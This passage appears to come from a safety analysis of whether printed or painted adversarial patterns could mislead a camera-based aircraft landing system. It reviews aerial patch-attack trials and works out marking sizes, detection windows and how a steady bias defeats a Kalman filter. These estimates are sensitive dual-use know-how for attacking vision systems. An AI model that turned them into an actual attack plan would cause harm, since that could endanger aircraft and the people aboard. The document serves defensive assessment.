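Researchers have tried to make patterns that withstand loss of detail. Bagley and colleagues group a patch's pixels into single-colour blocks and adjust the blocks' shape and colour as they compute the attack. In a digital test against software that detects people, their best patch cut average precision to 16 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the patch from *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* and 92 per cent for random colours.

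They then showed their patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures and filmed them from 2 to 9 metres away, at up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees up or down. Their patches usually did better than the older one, and some still worked at the widest angles. The effect tended to fade with distance, with large, unexplained jumps. The physical results against detectors the attack had not used were too poor to report.

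The block counts are more relevant to a runway than the success rates. Bagley and colleagues found that patches with fewer than about 1,000 blocks were ineffective. A camera needs at least one pixel per block, so the patch would have to cover about 32 by 32 pixels. For the prototype's camera on a 3-degree slope, the marking would have to be about 26 metres wide and 660 metres long at one nautical mile, or 8 metres wide and 200 metres long at 0.3 nautical miles. The 1,000-block minimum gives a sense of how much detail one successful kind of attack needs, but it may not apply to a runway network, which might be easier to mislead than a person detector.

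*Robust Adversarial Patch for Object Detection Using Self-Similarity for Multiscale Attacks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a patch whose pattern resembles itself at different sizes. From far away the camera can pick up the large version, and from close up it can pick up a small version even if part of the patch is outside the picture. The method also simulates the blur caused by distance while computing the pattern. The abstract reports high success in digital tests and robustness to changes in light, motion and angle in simulated and physical tests, but gives no figures.

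Self-similarity addresses the sevenfold change in size, but it can't restore detail that the camera never recorded. The large version of the pattern must be visible at the greatest distance where the attack is supposed to work. At 2 nautical miles, a ten-metre square is too small in the image to show any version of the pattern.

### What motion and weather did to printed patches

The most direct test of motion blur is in *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which studied patches that hide cars from an overhead camera. Driving real cars fast in a small area would have been dangerous, so the researchers put printed patches on three palm-sized model cars with pull-back motors. One detector's average confidence was 0.92 for the moving cars without patches and 0.11 with them, below the usual threshold of 0.5 for reporting an object. For a second detector, which had extra training on images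 from the site, average confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.23.

Wang and colleagues computed the patches with simulated changes in size, angle, brightness, contrast and noise, but not motion blur. They also penalised abrupt colour changes, and the resulting smooth colours probably helped the patches withstand blur. The result is hard to apply to a runway without knowing how many pixels the blur covered. The camera also saw the patches from above, whereas a camera on a landing aircraft would see them nearly edge-on. Still, the result shows that visible motion blur does not always stop an attack.

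Blur also reduced the confidence of a third detector, which Wang and colleagues had trained to resist patches. With no patches present, its confidence was 0.92 on stationary, full-sized cars but only 0.65 on the moving model cars. They suspect that the model cars' features looked too different from those in the training images. Engineers who rely on blur to disrupt a pattern should also check how it affects the landing system.

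Simulated weather weakened the attack without stopping it. In clear images, a digitally inserted patch cut the first detector's confidence from 0.83 to 0.14. With random weather effects added, the patch cut it from 0.63 to 0.23. About two-thirds of the difference between these drops arose because the weather effects lowered the detector's confidence even for cars without the patch. In another digital test, on images from a moving drone with some jitter, the patch cut confidence from 0.78 to 0.04.

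### Whether a shallow angle defeats a pattern

*AdvScene* has the most detailed evidence on viewing angle. It covers printed patches on seven objects, including road signs and a laptop, with an average of about 305 photographs per scene. The table shows how often the patches made an image classifier give the attacker's chosen answer.

| Distance | Angle under 15° | 15° to 45° | Over 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
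| Under 1 m | 63% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 61% | 49% | 67% |
| Over 3 m | 25% | 20% | not reported |

A steep angle defeated the attack almost completely at less than a metre but did not weaken it at 1 to 3 metres. There were only seven scenes, so this difference may reflect which objects the researchers photographed from which positions, but it undermines any simple rule that a patch stops working beyond a certain angle. Distance had a more consistent effect than angle.

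Digital tests can overstate an attack's success. When the researchers pasted the same patterns onto images and warped them to match the camera's position, the predicted success rate for those close, steep views was 60 per cent rather than 0.2 per cent, because the pasted patterns stayed too legible. A runway patch lies at a far more extreme angle, so a study that pastes one into approach images needs to reproduce the foreshortening and loss of pixels accurately. Otherwise, the predicted success rate could be high for a pattern that the camera would record as a thin streak.

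An aircraft approaching a runway views it at a very shallow but predictable angle. The patches in *AdvScene* were computed from a single view, and in its larger simulated tests they became less effective as the camera moved away from that view. But on a straight approach, the camera stays within a fraction of a degree of the slope an attacker would plan for. Banking may not protect the aircraft much, since rotating the camera about its line of sight weakened the patches less than other movements did. The shallow angle protects the aircraft mainly by limiting how many rows of pixels the pattern covers.

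Long stripes along the runway largely avoid that limit. They would also hold up well when the aircraft pitches, because pitching would blur only their ends. They would still appear to lean whenever the aircraft drifted off the centreline, and the lean would increase as it descended. A developer could test such stripes in simulation, using recorded aircraft movements and a model of the camera.

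## Results of trials with printed patches seen from the air

In several trials, researchers have printed patches, set them out and filmed or photographed them from above. All of these trials attacked networks that detect cars, parked aircraft or other objects on the ground, not runways. They are still the closest field evidence available, because the patches had to work when printed and captured by a real camera in real light.

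The two best-documented outdoor trials had conflicting results. In one, a printed patch cut a detector's confidence score for a car by up to 80 per cent. In the other, the researchers found no video frame in which a patch worked.

### A street and a car park

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, attacked YOLOv3, a common detector that they had trained further on overhead pictures of cars. They had full access to the detector and tested the attack on a side street seen from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and in a car park seen from a drone at 60 metres.

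At each site, the researchers took several hundred photographs and used them to compute a patch, randomly varying its size, rotation, brightness, contrast and noise in the process (a form of expectation over transformation). Each patch therefore suited one network, one place and one camera height. One design was a 1.19 by 0.84 metre sheet for the car's roof. The other was three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, laid on the ground around the car so that the attacker need not touch it.

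The detector gives each box it draws an objectness score from 0 to 1, its confidence that the box contains an object. Du and colleagues used 0.5 as the detection threshold. They filmed three cars with and without printed patches and compared the average scores. The table shows how much the patches lowered the scores.

| Car and conditions | Street, patch on roof | Street, strips around car | Car park, patch on roof |
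|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, parked in sun | 75% | 57% | 49% |
| White, parked in sun | 72% | 25% | 25% |
| Grey, parked in shade | 75% | not tested | not tested |
| White, parked in shade | 80% | not tested | not tested |
| Blue, parked in shade | not tested | not tested | 79% |
| Grey, moving | 66% | not tested | not tested |
| White, moving | 71% | not tested | not tested |

A patch can lower a car's score without hiding the car from the detector. If a car normally scores 0.9, a 75 per cent reduction leaves about 0.23, well below the threshold, but a 25 per cent reduction leaves about 0.68, which is still high enough for the detector to report the car. The roof patch therefore probably hid the cars in the street most of the time, but failed to hide the white car in the car park.

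Du and colleagues also did not film a printed patch of random colours as a control, so the outdoor results don't show how much of the reduction in confidence came from the computed pattern. In the digital tests, a roof patch of random colours reduced confidence by 29 per cent in the street and 51 per cent in the car park, just by covering part of the car. For the white car in the car park, the detector's confidence fell less outdoors than it had with random colours in the digital test.

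The digital tests did not predict which site would give better results. The car park patch reduced confidence by 88 per cent digitally, compared with 71 per cent for the street patch, but it did worse outdoors on both cars that the team filmed parked in the sun at both sites. The extra 20 metres of height may explain this, but the patches and cameras also differed.

The trial produced 7,351 frames, which at 25 frames a second is less than five minutes of video of three cars. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the number of cars and conditions is a better measure of the amount of evidence than the number of frames.

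### The desert trial

In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues tested a harder case. Most of them worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and one worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which also published the study. They attacked four versions of the object detector Faster R-CNN. One was trained only on everyday photographs, and the other three were trained further on images from satellites, aircraft or a low-flying drone.

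A drone followed a Jeep around a property in the Californian desert, mostly at 400 feet (122 metres), and recorded 22 videos. The team fixed patches to the Jeep in some tests and laid them along its route in others. The main patches were 4 feet (1.2 metres) square and printed on matt paper. They were meant to make the detector report objects that were not there and miss real ones nearby.

The patches worked when applied digitally. Against the version of the detector trained on pictures taken from aircraft, the larger patch cut average precision from 0.45 to zero, while a random patch of the same size cut it to 0.27. Outdoors, the printed patches had no visible effect in any frame.

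Hartnett and colleagues then checked their own work for mistakes. When they photographed the printed patches close up with a phone, the detector reported many false objects, so printing had not ruined the patterns. Patches pasted digitally into the desert images also worked. But when they photographed the Jeep with several patches attached, again with a phone, the patches had no effect. They suspected that scale or lighting was the cause, and mainly suspected scale.

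The smaller satellite patch was 160 pixels wide, and each pixel covered 30 centimetres of ground, so the digital patch was equivalent to a sheet 48 metres wide. The printed patch was 40 times smaller. In another digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5 per cent of its original size removed its effect completely.

The camera may not have recorded much of the pattern either. Hartnett and colleagues do not specify the drone's lens, but if it covered about 75 degrees horizontally, a 1.2-metre sheet 122 metres away would be about 12 pixels wide in ordinary high-definition video. A pattern designed with 160 pixels on each side would lose nearly all its detail.

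In its summary of the study, CSET concludes that the real-world threat from such attacks "may be overstated". The trial supports that conclusion for attacks prepared in this way, but the preparation was weak. The team trained only one patch with random changes of size, and it did no better outdoors. They judged the videos by eye and did not count detections. Some of the detectors were also poor. The satellite version had an average precision of 0.05, compared with 0.28 for the winner of the competition that supplied its training images.

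Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and do not claim that every physical attack would fail. But they tested one attack method with one Jeep, which is too little evidence for their statement that such attacks do not seem to pose an immediate threat to safety-critical systems.

Differences in preparation and filming may explain why the two trials had different results. Du and colleagues computed their patches from photographs taken at the same site and from the same height, and simulated the printed size. Hartnett and colleagues used pictures of other places at very different scales, then filmed from at least twice as far away. It seems that a printed patch can work when the attacker can rehearse in nearly the same conditions as the attack.

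An attacker at an airport would know the approach path in advance, which is closer to the first case. But the distance shrinks throughout the approach. An aircraft flying at 70 knots, one nautical mile from the threshold, gets 10 per cent closer in about five seconds. A patch as sensitive to size as the one in the desert study's digital example would soon stop working on the runway detector, which receives the full image.

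### On the roof or around the car

Woo and Lee's 2026 study is often the source of the highest figure in this field, an 85.51 per cent reduction in objectness. That was the digital result for strips around the car, compared with 72.59 per cent for the roof patch, also tested digitally. Woo and Lee used the same type of detector and the same patch sizes as Du and colleagues, and added a design with strips on only two sides of the car.

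The paper concludes that the patches' ranking reverses outdoors, where the roof patch does better. However, its table of outdoor results cites Du and colleagues and has the same eleven values, and its frame totals equal the sums of that team's frame counts. This appears to be the same outdoor experiment, so the two papers should count as one field trial. The evidence for the reversal also comes from only two cars, both parked in the sun.

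Woo and Lee's explanation for the reversal is still plausible. Strips around a car work by changing its surroundings, and software can place them exactly. Outdoors, a small placement error or a change in the camera's position alters how they line up with the car. A roof patch moves with the car and stays in view.

The strips' narrow shape may also matter. The overhead pictures used to train the detector showed about 15 centimetres of ground per pixel. At that scale, a 20-centimetre strip is little more than one pixel wide, while the roof patch covers about 8 by 6 pixels. If the outdoor images reached the network at a similar scale, most of the pattern on the strips would have disappeared. Foreshortening could also make most of a pattern painted across a runway disappear.

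Woo and Lee's average precision results also weaken the claimed reversal, because the roof patch was already the better one digitally by that measure. The table gives their results on images without added weather. A stronger attack has a higher figure for lost confidence and a lower average precision, which was 56.2 per cent without a patch.

| Patch | Confidence lost, no weather in training | Confidence lost, weather in training | Average precision, no weather in training | Average precision, weather in training |
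|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 72.6% | 53.8% | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| Around the car | 85.5% | 79.4% | 7.5% | 4.9% |
| On two sides | 67.4% | 66.5% | 10.9% | 5.5% |

Average precision also depends on false detections and on how well the boxes fit, so the best performer can differ between the two measures, as it does here.

### Why simulated weather did not reliably help

Adding simulated rain and fog to the training images, which might be expected to help a patch work outdoors, made it less effective in Du and colleagues' digital tests. In the street scene, a roof patch trained with simulated weather reduced the detector's confidence by 60 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for one trained without it. Even when weather was added to the test images, the patch trained with weather did worse, reducing confidence by 56 per cent compared with 62 per cent.

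Woo and Lee also found that, for all three designs, patches trained with weather effects lowered the detector's confidence less. They suggest that fog, rain and large changes in brightness alter the whole picture so much that each image leads to different changes in the pattern. Fog and blur also hide part of the patch during training. Woo and Lee's darkening effect could multiply the brightness by any factor from zero to one, and a nearly black image gives the software little information about which colours mislead the detector.

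In the table, however, weather training improved every patch as measured by average precision. Du and colleagues found the opposite on that measure too, so the evidence is mixed, and all of it is digital. Because of their digital results, Du and colleagues printed only patches computed without weather, and they filmed them in sun and shade, not in rain or fog. These studies therefore don't show that weather training would make a printed patch worse, or that bad weather would protect an aircraft.

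### Later trials, many of them with models

*ARMOR* reports the strongest attack result since then. Wang and colleagues tested a printed roof patch in the same street setting, and it cut the original detector's average confidence from 0.83 to 0.01. For a version with extra training on images of the street, confidence fell from 0.96 to 0.38, although the researchers had computed the patch against the original version. The printed patch worked about as well as the digital one.

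It is unclear how independent this result is. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they filmed new videos. Their figures without a patch are identical to those from the digital test, so these figures probably come from the older photographs.

The detector trained to resist patches, using random patches on the cars and blacked-out backgrounds, kept a confidence of 0.75 under the printed attack. A network with ordinary training can therefore be much easier to attack than one trained to resist patches. Changing the network also helped. In a digital test, the patch computed against YOLOv3 lowered the confidence of a much smaller, newer detector only from 0.66 to 0.55, still above the usual threshold.

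Other teams have used scale models. A model car at one-fiftieth scale, photographed from one-fiftieth of the distance, covers as many pixels as the real car. These trials do not reproduce the haze, the vibration or the difficulty of laying out a large printed sheet.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, put printed decals on die-cast vehicles and recorded no successes at all. Their simulation had predicted a success rate of 12.1 per cent. With no successes in *n* trials, the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is

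1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The reported limit of 13.3 per cent corresponds to about 21 trials. If the true success rate were 12.1 per cent, as in simulation, all 21 trials would still fail about 7 per cent of the time. The result counts against the attack but doesn't rule out the simulated rate.

Two of their simulated results are more informative. The first compares the computed decals with ordinary decals of the same size. Against four detectors, the computed decals caused failures at most 2.6 percentage points more often. The difference was much larger for some networks that label every pixel of an image, one of which failed on 77 per cent of vehicles with a computed decal and 17 per cent with an ordinary one. Results for one kind of network may therefore be a poor guide to another, and a runway extractor differs from both kinds tested here.

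Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate pattern for each of 24 images, with no limits on colour or detail, and these patterns erased an average of 47 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch. A single pattern meant for all vehicles and views erased 6.5 per cent. An attacker can't change a runway marking between frames, so only the single-pattern result is relevant to a landing approach.

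Some tests on scale models were more successful. *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (2024) used a 2-centimetre patch on a model car to represent a drone's view from 30 to 60 metres. On grass, a patch in matching colours cut average precision to 27.4 per cent, compared with 30.8 per cent for an earlier design that had done better in digital tests. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, patches hid most of the model aircraft at several angles and distances. *CBA* (2023) reports that patterns placed around aircraft, not on them, worked in physical tests under different lighting and viewing angles. Given this result, the poor performance of the strips in the street does not show that patterns beside a target always fail outdoors.

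### From a car roof to a runway

The two outdoor trials are less relevant to an aircraft approaching a runway than their camera heights suggest. An aircraft one nautical mile from the runway is about 100 metres up, which is between those heights. But the drones were above or near the patch, while the aircraft is nearly two kilometres away and its camera views the patch almost edge-on.

The table compares the trials with an approach through the operational volume of Daedalean's prototype. The comparison assumes a ten-metre-square sheet at the threshold of a runway 1,500 metres long and 30 metres wide, and a car that covers about 8 square metres seen from above.

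| | Street | Car park | Desert | Landing aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera height | 40 m | 60 m | mostly 122 m | about 200 m down to 30 m |
| Distance to the patch | at least 40 m | about 60 m | at least 122 m for most footage | 3,700 m down to 560 m |
| Viewing angle | looking down from a balcony | from overhead | from above, varying | about 3 degrees to the ground |
| Patch area compared with target | 12% | 12% | about 18% | 0.2% |
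| Apparent size of the patch | up to 1.7° × 1.2° | 1.1° × 0.8° | up to 0.6° × 0.6° | 0.3° × 0.02° at one nautical mile |
| Duration | about 3 minutes of video with patches | 43 seconds of video with patches | 22 videos | about 90 seconds, once |

Patches generally work better when they are larger relative to the target. *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (2023) assumes this also holds for patterns in the background, and adds that these work better close to the target. An attacker would need about 5,500 square metres of material to cover 12 per cent of the runway.

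Matching the apparent size is just as hard. From one nautical mile out, a flat marking that starts at the threshold would have to be about 680 metres long and 37 metres wide, which is wider than the runway, to look as large as the car park patch did from the drone. At 0.3 nautical miles, it would still have to be 200 metres long and 11 metres wide. No published trial shows whether a smaller marking would work against a runway network.

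A minute of video of a parked car is also not equivalent to a minute of an approach. The video shows roughly the same view throughout, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next. During an approach the view keeps changing, and the attacker gets one attempt.

These trials show that a pattern can still work when it is printed and seen in daylight. A paper sheet of about one square metre lowered a detector's confidence in full-sized cars, in sun and shade, and while the cars were moving. The trials do not show that a similar sheet would affect a landing. Everyone who made a successful outdoor patch had photographs of the site and access to either the target network or the one it was trained from.

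Good digital results did not predict how the patches would perform outdoors. One team used a drone to test a published attack method in a desert, and the attack failed. That trial does not prove the attack is impossible, because its patches were the wrong size.

The figure of 85.51 per cent does not come from the outdoor trials, where the same design reduced confidence by 57 per cent on one car and 25 per cent on the other. The best outdoor ratio, 0.197, means that the average score fell to about a fifth of its normal value. It is not a success rate, and it comes from one white car parked in the shade. The range of 0.197 to 0.343 in the abstract of Woo and Lee's paper covers only the street. In the car park, the ratio was as high as 0.746.

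These trials measured whether a detector missed an object and, in the desert, whether it also reported a false one. No trial with a printed pattern seen from the air has tested the more dangerous attack, which shifts the computed pose without triggering an alert.

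## How long a false reading must last during an approach

A landing system computes a new position several times a second, so one wrong reading rarely matters. To move an aircraft off its path, a pattern must cause wrong readings continuously for several seconds, during a part of the approach when the pattern is clearly visible to the camera.

### The time available

Daedalean's prototype gives guidance from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the threshold, a distance of 1.7 nautical miles. An aircraft with a groundspeed of *V* knots covers that distance in 3,600 × 1.7/*V* seconds. The table compares a light aircraft at 70 knots with an aircraft at 140 knots, which is closer to an airliner's approach speed.

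| | 70 knots | 140 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles | 87 s | 44 s |
| Images at 6 per second | about 520 | about 260 |
| Detector runs, one every 1.4 s | about 62 | about 31 |
| Time from 0.3 nautical miles to the threshold | 15 s | 8 s |

Wind changes these times. A light aircraft flying at 70 knots into a 15-knot headwind covers the ground at 55 knots and takes 111 seconds. The number of detector runs reflects the slow computer on the 2021 test flights, which the developers planned to replace.

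For much of this time, a flat marking is too small in the image to matter. The next table shows how long, during an approach on a 3-degree slope, a marking that starts at the threshold is at least ten pixels tall in the prototype's camera image. The ten-pixel minimum is an assumption, because nobody appears to have measured how many pixels a pattern needs to mislead a runway network.

| Length of marking | Ten pixels tall from | Time left at 70 knots | Time left at 140 knots |
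|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 560 m | under 0.1 s | under 0.1 s |
| 100 m | 1,120 m | 16 s | 8 s |
| 150 m | 1,670 m | 31 s | 16 s |
| 200 m | 2,230 m | 47 s | 23 s |
| 332 m | 3,700 m | 87 s | 44 s |

A camera can make out a detailed pattern for less time than a simple one. Bagley and colleagues' patches need at least about 1,000 blocks of colour. To show the camera that many during the last ten seconds of guidance at 70 knots, a marking would have to be about 330 metres long and 13 metres wide.

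### What the tracker does with missed and false detections

The tracking software accepts a runway only after a series of detections and drops it only after a series of misses. Balduzzi and colleagues work through examples in which a series is five or ten frames long.

The rule is very effective against random false detections. Suppose the detector reports a false runway in one frame in ten, at a random place each time. The chance that five consecutive frames all contain a false runway within the same 1 per cent of the image is at most (0.01 × 0.1)⁵, or one in 10¹⁵. The rule doesn't protect in this way against a fixed marking. If a marking fooled the detector in 90 per cent of frames, the tracker would accept it after about seven frames on average, which would take just over a second at six frames a second, or about ten seconds at the test flights' slower rate.

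An attacker who wants to hide the real runway has to make the detector miss it in consecutive frames. If the detector misses the runway with probability *p* in each frame, independently of the others, the average wait for *n* misses in a row is (*p*⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *p*) frames.

| Share of frames missed | Average wait for 5 in a row | Average wait for 10 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 hours | 59 years |
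| 50% | 10 s | almost 6 minutes |
| 90% | 1.2 s | 3 s |

If a system drops the runway track after ten missed frames in a row, a patch that hides the runway in half of all frames would break the track on only about one approach in five at 70 knots. The real figure could be higher, because a fixed pattern tends to work in neighbouring frames or in none of them, which produces longer runs of misses. A study that reports only the share of frames in which its patch worked therefore omits the length of the longest unbroken run, which readers need.

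### One bad frame, random errors and a steady bias

The Kalman filter handles wrong positions rather than missing runways. It moves its predicted position part of the way towards each new reading, and the fraction it moves is the gain, *K*. If the last estimate was wrong by *e* and the new reading is wrong by *b*, the new estimate is wrong by

(1 − *K*)*e* + *Kb*,

provided the filter predicts the aircraft's movement accurately.

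The table applies this formula to a height error of 20 metres, with six readings a second and a gain of 0.1. The gain is illustrative, because a real filter recalculates it for every frame. For the random errors, each reading is equally likely to be 20 metres too high or too low, and the table gives the typical size of the resulting error.

| Time since the first bad reading | One bad reading | Random errors in every reading | Steady 20 m bias |
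|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 1 s | 1.1 m | 4.0 m | 10.4 m |
| 3 s | 0.3 m | 4.6 m | 17.3 m |
| 5 s | 0.1 m | 4.6 m | 19.2 m |

A single false reading has little effect on the approach. Random errors have a larger effect, but they keep changing direction, so the aircraft has little time to respond to any of them. If the error is a steady bias, the filter delays it by a few seconds and then passes on nearly all of it.

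In the simulations by Shoouri and colleagues, the aircraft tolerated a height error of nearly 8 metres at 800 metres from the runway. With the filter in this example, a steady bias of 20 metres pushes the height error past that limit in less than a second. A bias of 10 metres takes 2.7 seconds to do so, and a bias below 8 metres never does.

The aircraft then needs time to move. If the autopilot calculates that the aircraft is 8 metres too high and corrects this over ten seconds, the aircraft must descend 0.8 metres per second faster than the normal 1.9 at 70 knots. With a 10-metre bias, the filter's delay and the correction take a total of about 13 seconds. A 100-metre marking is at least ten pixels tall for 16 seconds at 70 knots but for only 8 at 140, so the attack would just fit into a light aircraft's approach but would take too long against the faster aircraft. A more aggressive autopilot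 would shorten the time the attacker needs.

If the pattern made the extractor's four networks disagree, the gain would fall. At a gain of 0.01, the 20-metre bias would shift the estimate by only about 5 metres in five seconds. An attacker would therefore want all four networks to produce the same error with high confidence.

Some filters also reject sudden jumps. Shoouri and colleagues' filter tracks the runway's corners in the image, and when a detected corner is far from its previous position, the filter ignores it and uses its own prediction. This should stop a 20-metre error that appears all at once. But an error that grows steadily to 20 metres over 15 seconds increases by only 0.22 metres per frame, less than their system's average height error of 0.69 metres. A marking that gets larger in the image as the aircraft approaches might cause such a gradual error, although nobody appears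 to have demonstrated this.

Balduzzi and colleagues suggest monitoring the gap between each reading and the filter's prediction. In the example, that gap is 20 metres at first but less than 3 metres three seconds later, because the prediction has moved toward the false readings. The monitor would have to raise an alert in those first seconds. After that, the filter has no other data that could reveal the error, because the team left out motion sensors and the pilot's control inputs to make the output depend on images alone. Shoouri and colleagues took height from the aircraft's barometer because their camera's height estimates were less reliable. A false height from the camera would have much less effect on a system built that way.

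No attacker was involved in the Florida flights, but the wrong runway width in the database caused a steady bias that the filter did not correct. Balduzzi and colleagues also found one runway on which the network's errors were mostly in one direction, probably because it had too little training data. They excluded that runway from their analysis of the filter because it would have shifted the computed glide slope up or down. Excluding it was reasonable for a study of random errors, but the published analysis therefore doesn't cover the kind of error an attacker would want.

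### Errors that persist from frame to frame

Even ordinary errors are less independent from one reading to the next than the filter assumes. Balduzzi and colleagues measured how long the extractor's errors stay correlated, meaning how much time must pass before a new reading counts as independent of an old one. Averaged over the real approaches in the training set, this time was between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds for the five quantities they list. It varied a good deal between approaches. In one approach to Buochs, it ranged from 0.6 to 6 seconds.

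Three seconds is 18 frames at six frames a second, so the 520 images from an approach at 70 knots contain only about 29 independent readings, and the 260 images at 140 knots contain about 15. Saying that an attacker must "beat hundreds of frames" therefore greatly overstates the difficulty.

The filter also removes less error when errors persist from one reading to the next. In the example above, independent random errors of 20 metres left a typical error of 4.6 metres in the estimate. If the errors fade gradually, with a correlation time of three seconds, the same filter leaves about 14 metres. A designer could reduce this error by lowering the gain, but the system would then respond more slowly to real movements.

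Balduzzi and colleagues' own test of the Kalman filter did not include errors that are correlated from one frame to the next. They simulated a straight and a curved approach from 3 kilometres out, added random errors to the six numbers the extractor produces, and ran each approach 20 times, with a new, independent error for every frame. Without a filter, the computed positions were noisy, especially on the curved approach. A two-second moving average left some large errors on that approach, while the Kalman filter left none on either. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated errors were independent, and recommend including the correlation in a full analysis or using a filter designed for correlated errors. Their result is good evidence that the filter removes flicker, but little evidence that it would protect against a pattern that causes the same error for ten seconds.

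### A short window and a permanent marking

The short window supports the engineers' argument most when the aircraft is fast and the marking is short. The timing of the error also matters. One nautical mile out, a light aircraft is about 100 metres up and 51 seconds from the threshold, so an error that ends there leaves plenty of time for a correction.

An error that lasts until the aircraft is 0.3 nautical miles from the threshold leaves much less height and time to recover. The aircraft is then about 30 metres up, or 22 if the attack has brought it down by 8, and will reach the threshold in 15 seconds at 70 knots or 8 seconds at 140. In that time, whoever takes over must notice the problem, decide whether to go around and wait for the aircraft to respond. The filter adds further delay, because a bias leaves its estimate as slowly as it entered. In the example, 3 metres of a 20-metre error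 remain three seconds after the readings become correct.

A painted marking also gives an attacker more than one attempt, because it stays in place for every approach until somebody removes it. If it had a 1 per cent chance of working each time, and the approaches were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 approaches would be 39 per cent. In practice, the chance would be lower because aircraft with the same software will tend to respond to the marking in the same way, although differences in light, wind and speed would still cause some variation.

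Repetition has disadvantages for the attacker. *SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ordinary patch is always active, so the attacker can't choose when it works and has a harder time keeping it secret. The paper proposes a fixed patch whose effect changes when the attacker adds a separate trigger to the scene. Without such a trigger, a runway marking would affect every aircraft that uses the vulnerable system, and every crew that noticed false guidance could report it.

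### Drones that follow a person

Calculations like these can't show how a vehicle will respond to an attack. Researchers need a closed-loop test for that, in which the system's wrong output steers the vehicle and so changes what the camera sees next. The clearest example with aircraft is *FlyTrap*, presented by Xie, Fakih and colleagues in February 2026, which tested attacks on small drones designed to follow a person at a constant distance.

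A drone that follows a person estimates distance from the size of the box its tracking network draws around them. Xie and colleagues printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes the network draw a smaller box. The drone responds as if the person were moving away and flies closer. If the pattern halves the box's width and height, the drone has to halve its distance to restore the original size.

A fixed pattern would normally stop drawing the drone closer at that point. To keep the drone coming, the researchers simulated how the umbrella would look at each stage of the approach and computed a pattern that shrinks the box further as the camera gets nearer. They tested it on two tracking networks they had full access to, and the drone came within half a metre of the umbrella every time. Simpler patterns against the same two networks never brought it that close.

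However, for safety, a person carried the drone forward in these trials instead of flying it, until the box returned to its original size. The trials started from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres, so each 100 per cent success rate seems to be based on seven trials. With seven successes out of seven, the true rate could be as low as 65 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The researchers then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without access to their software.

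| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | came within 9 m on 60% of flights and within 6 m on 30%; no crashes |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | crashed on 60% of flights |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | crashed on 80% of flights |

Only one of the umbrellas worked on these drones, a simpler design whose pattern looks a little like a standing person. The false reading lasted long enough to move all three drones, but the DJI Mini 4 Pro never completed its approach. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones lack checks on the tracking result that the Mini 4 Pro has. A complete approach also required a short starting distance.

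Xie and colleagues also tested a published defence that looks for implausible behaviour over the last ten frames. On recorded video, it raised an alarm in 61 per cent of cases with the ordinary attack and 3 per cent with a version designed to evade the defence. Success against ordinary attacks therefore doesn't show that a check over time will stop attacks designed to evade it.

The results support the claim that a printed pattern can steer an aircraft through its camera, at least a small drone close by, but they transfer poorly to a runway approach. The attack worked best within 20 metres, and an umbrella one metre wide at 12 metres looks as large as an upright object 46 metres wide at 0.3 nautical miles. A person can also keep pointing an umbrella at a hovering drone for minutes, whereas an approach soon ends. Each false reading brings the drone closer and makes the umbrella look larger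 to its camera, but an error in a landing aircraft's position may move its camera away from the view the attacker planned for.

### Cars that drive on false readings

Road studies isolate the effect of persistence better. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) put a pattern on pedestrians' T-shirts that a simulated self-driving car could mistake for a stop sign. One pedestrian biased the car's detector but never stopped the car in ten runs. Two pedestrians standing still, each wearing half of a larger pattern, also failed to stop it. When the two walked alongside the car and stayed in its view, it came to a full stop in up to half the runs.

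The attack by a single pedestrian also depended on size, and succeeded when the researchers enlarged the pedestrian until the pattern was as big as a stop sign. A runway marking can't move with the aircraft, but unlike a pedestrian on the pavement, it stays in view because the aircraft flies towards it. How long a marking can sustain a false reading therefore depends mainly on how long it looks large enough.

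*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) tested something closer to a runway marking, a patch on the road surface 5.4 metres wide and 70 metres long, meant to make a lane-centring system drive into a concrete barrier or a truck. In the simulations, the car started 50 or 100 metres before the patch, at nine positions across the lane. It always steered towards the middle of the lane first, as it should, and the attack then had to overcome that correction. The attack succeeded in at least some of the demonstrations, so a flat, fixed pattern can mislead a vehicle for long enough to cause a crash in simulation. But the car drove up to the patch and over it, while the landing prototype stops giving guidance 560 metres before the threshold.

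Software that takes a network's uncertainty into account can greatly reduce the effect of such a patch. In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021), a simulated car drove at 20 metres per second towards patches 40, 80 or 120 metres ahead. The car could stray far from its path with the original software. When the software used the uncertainty of its predictions, the car stayed in its lane and deviated by only 0.1 to 0.4 metres, which was 55 to 91 per cent less than before. This supports weighting readings by uncertainty, as the landing prototype's filter does, though weighting would help less against a pattern that caused errors with low estimated uncertainty.

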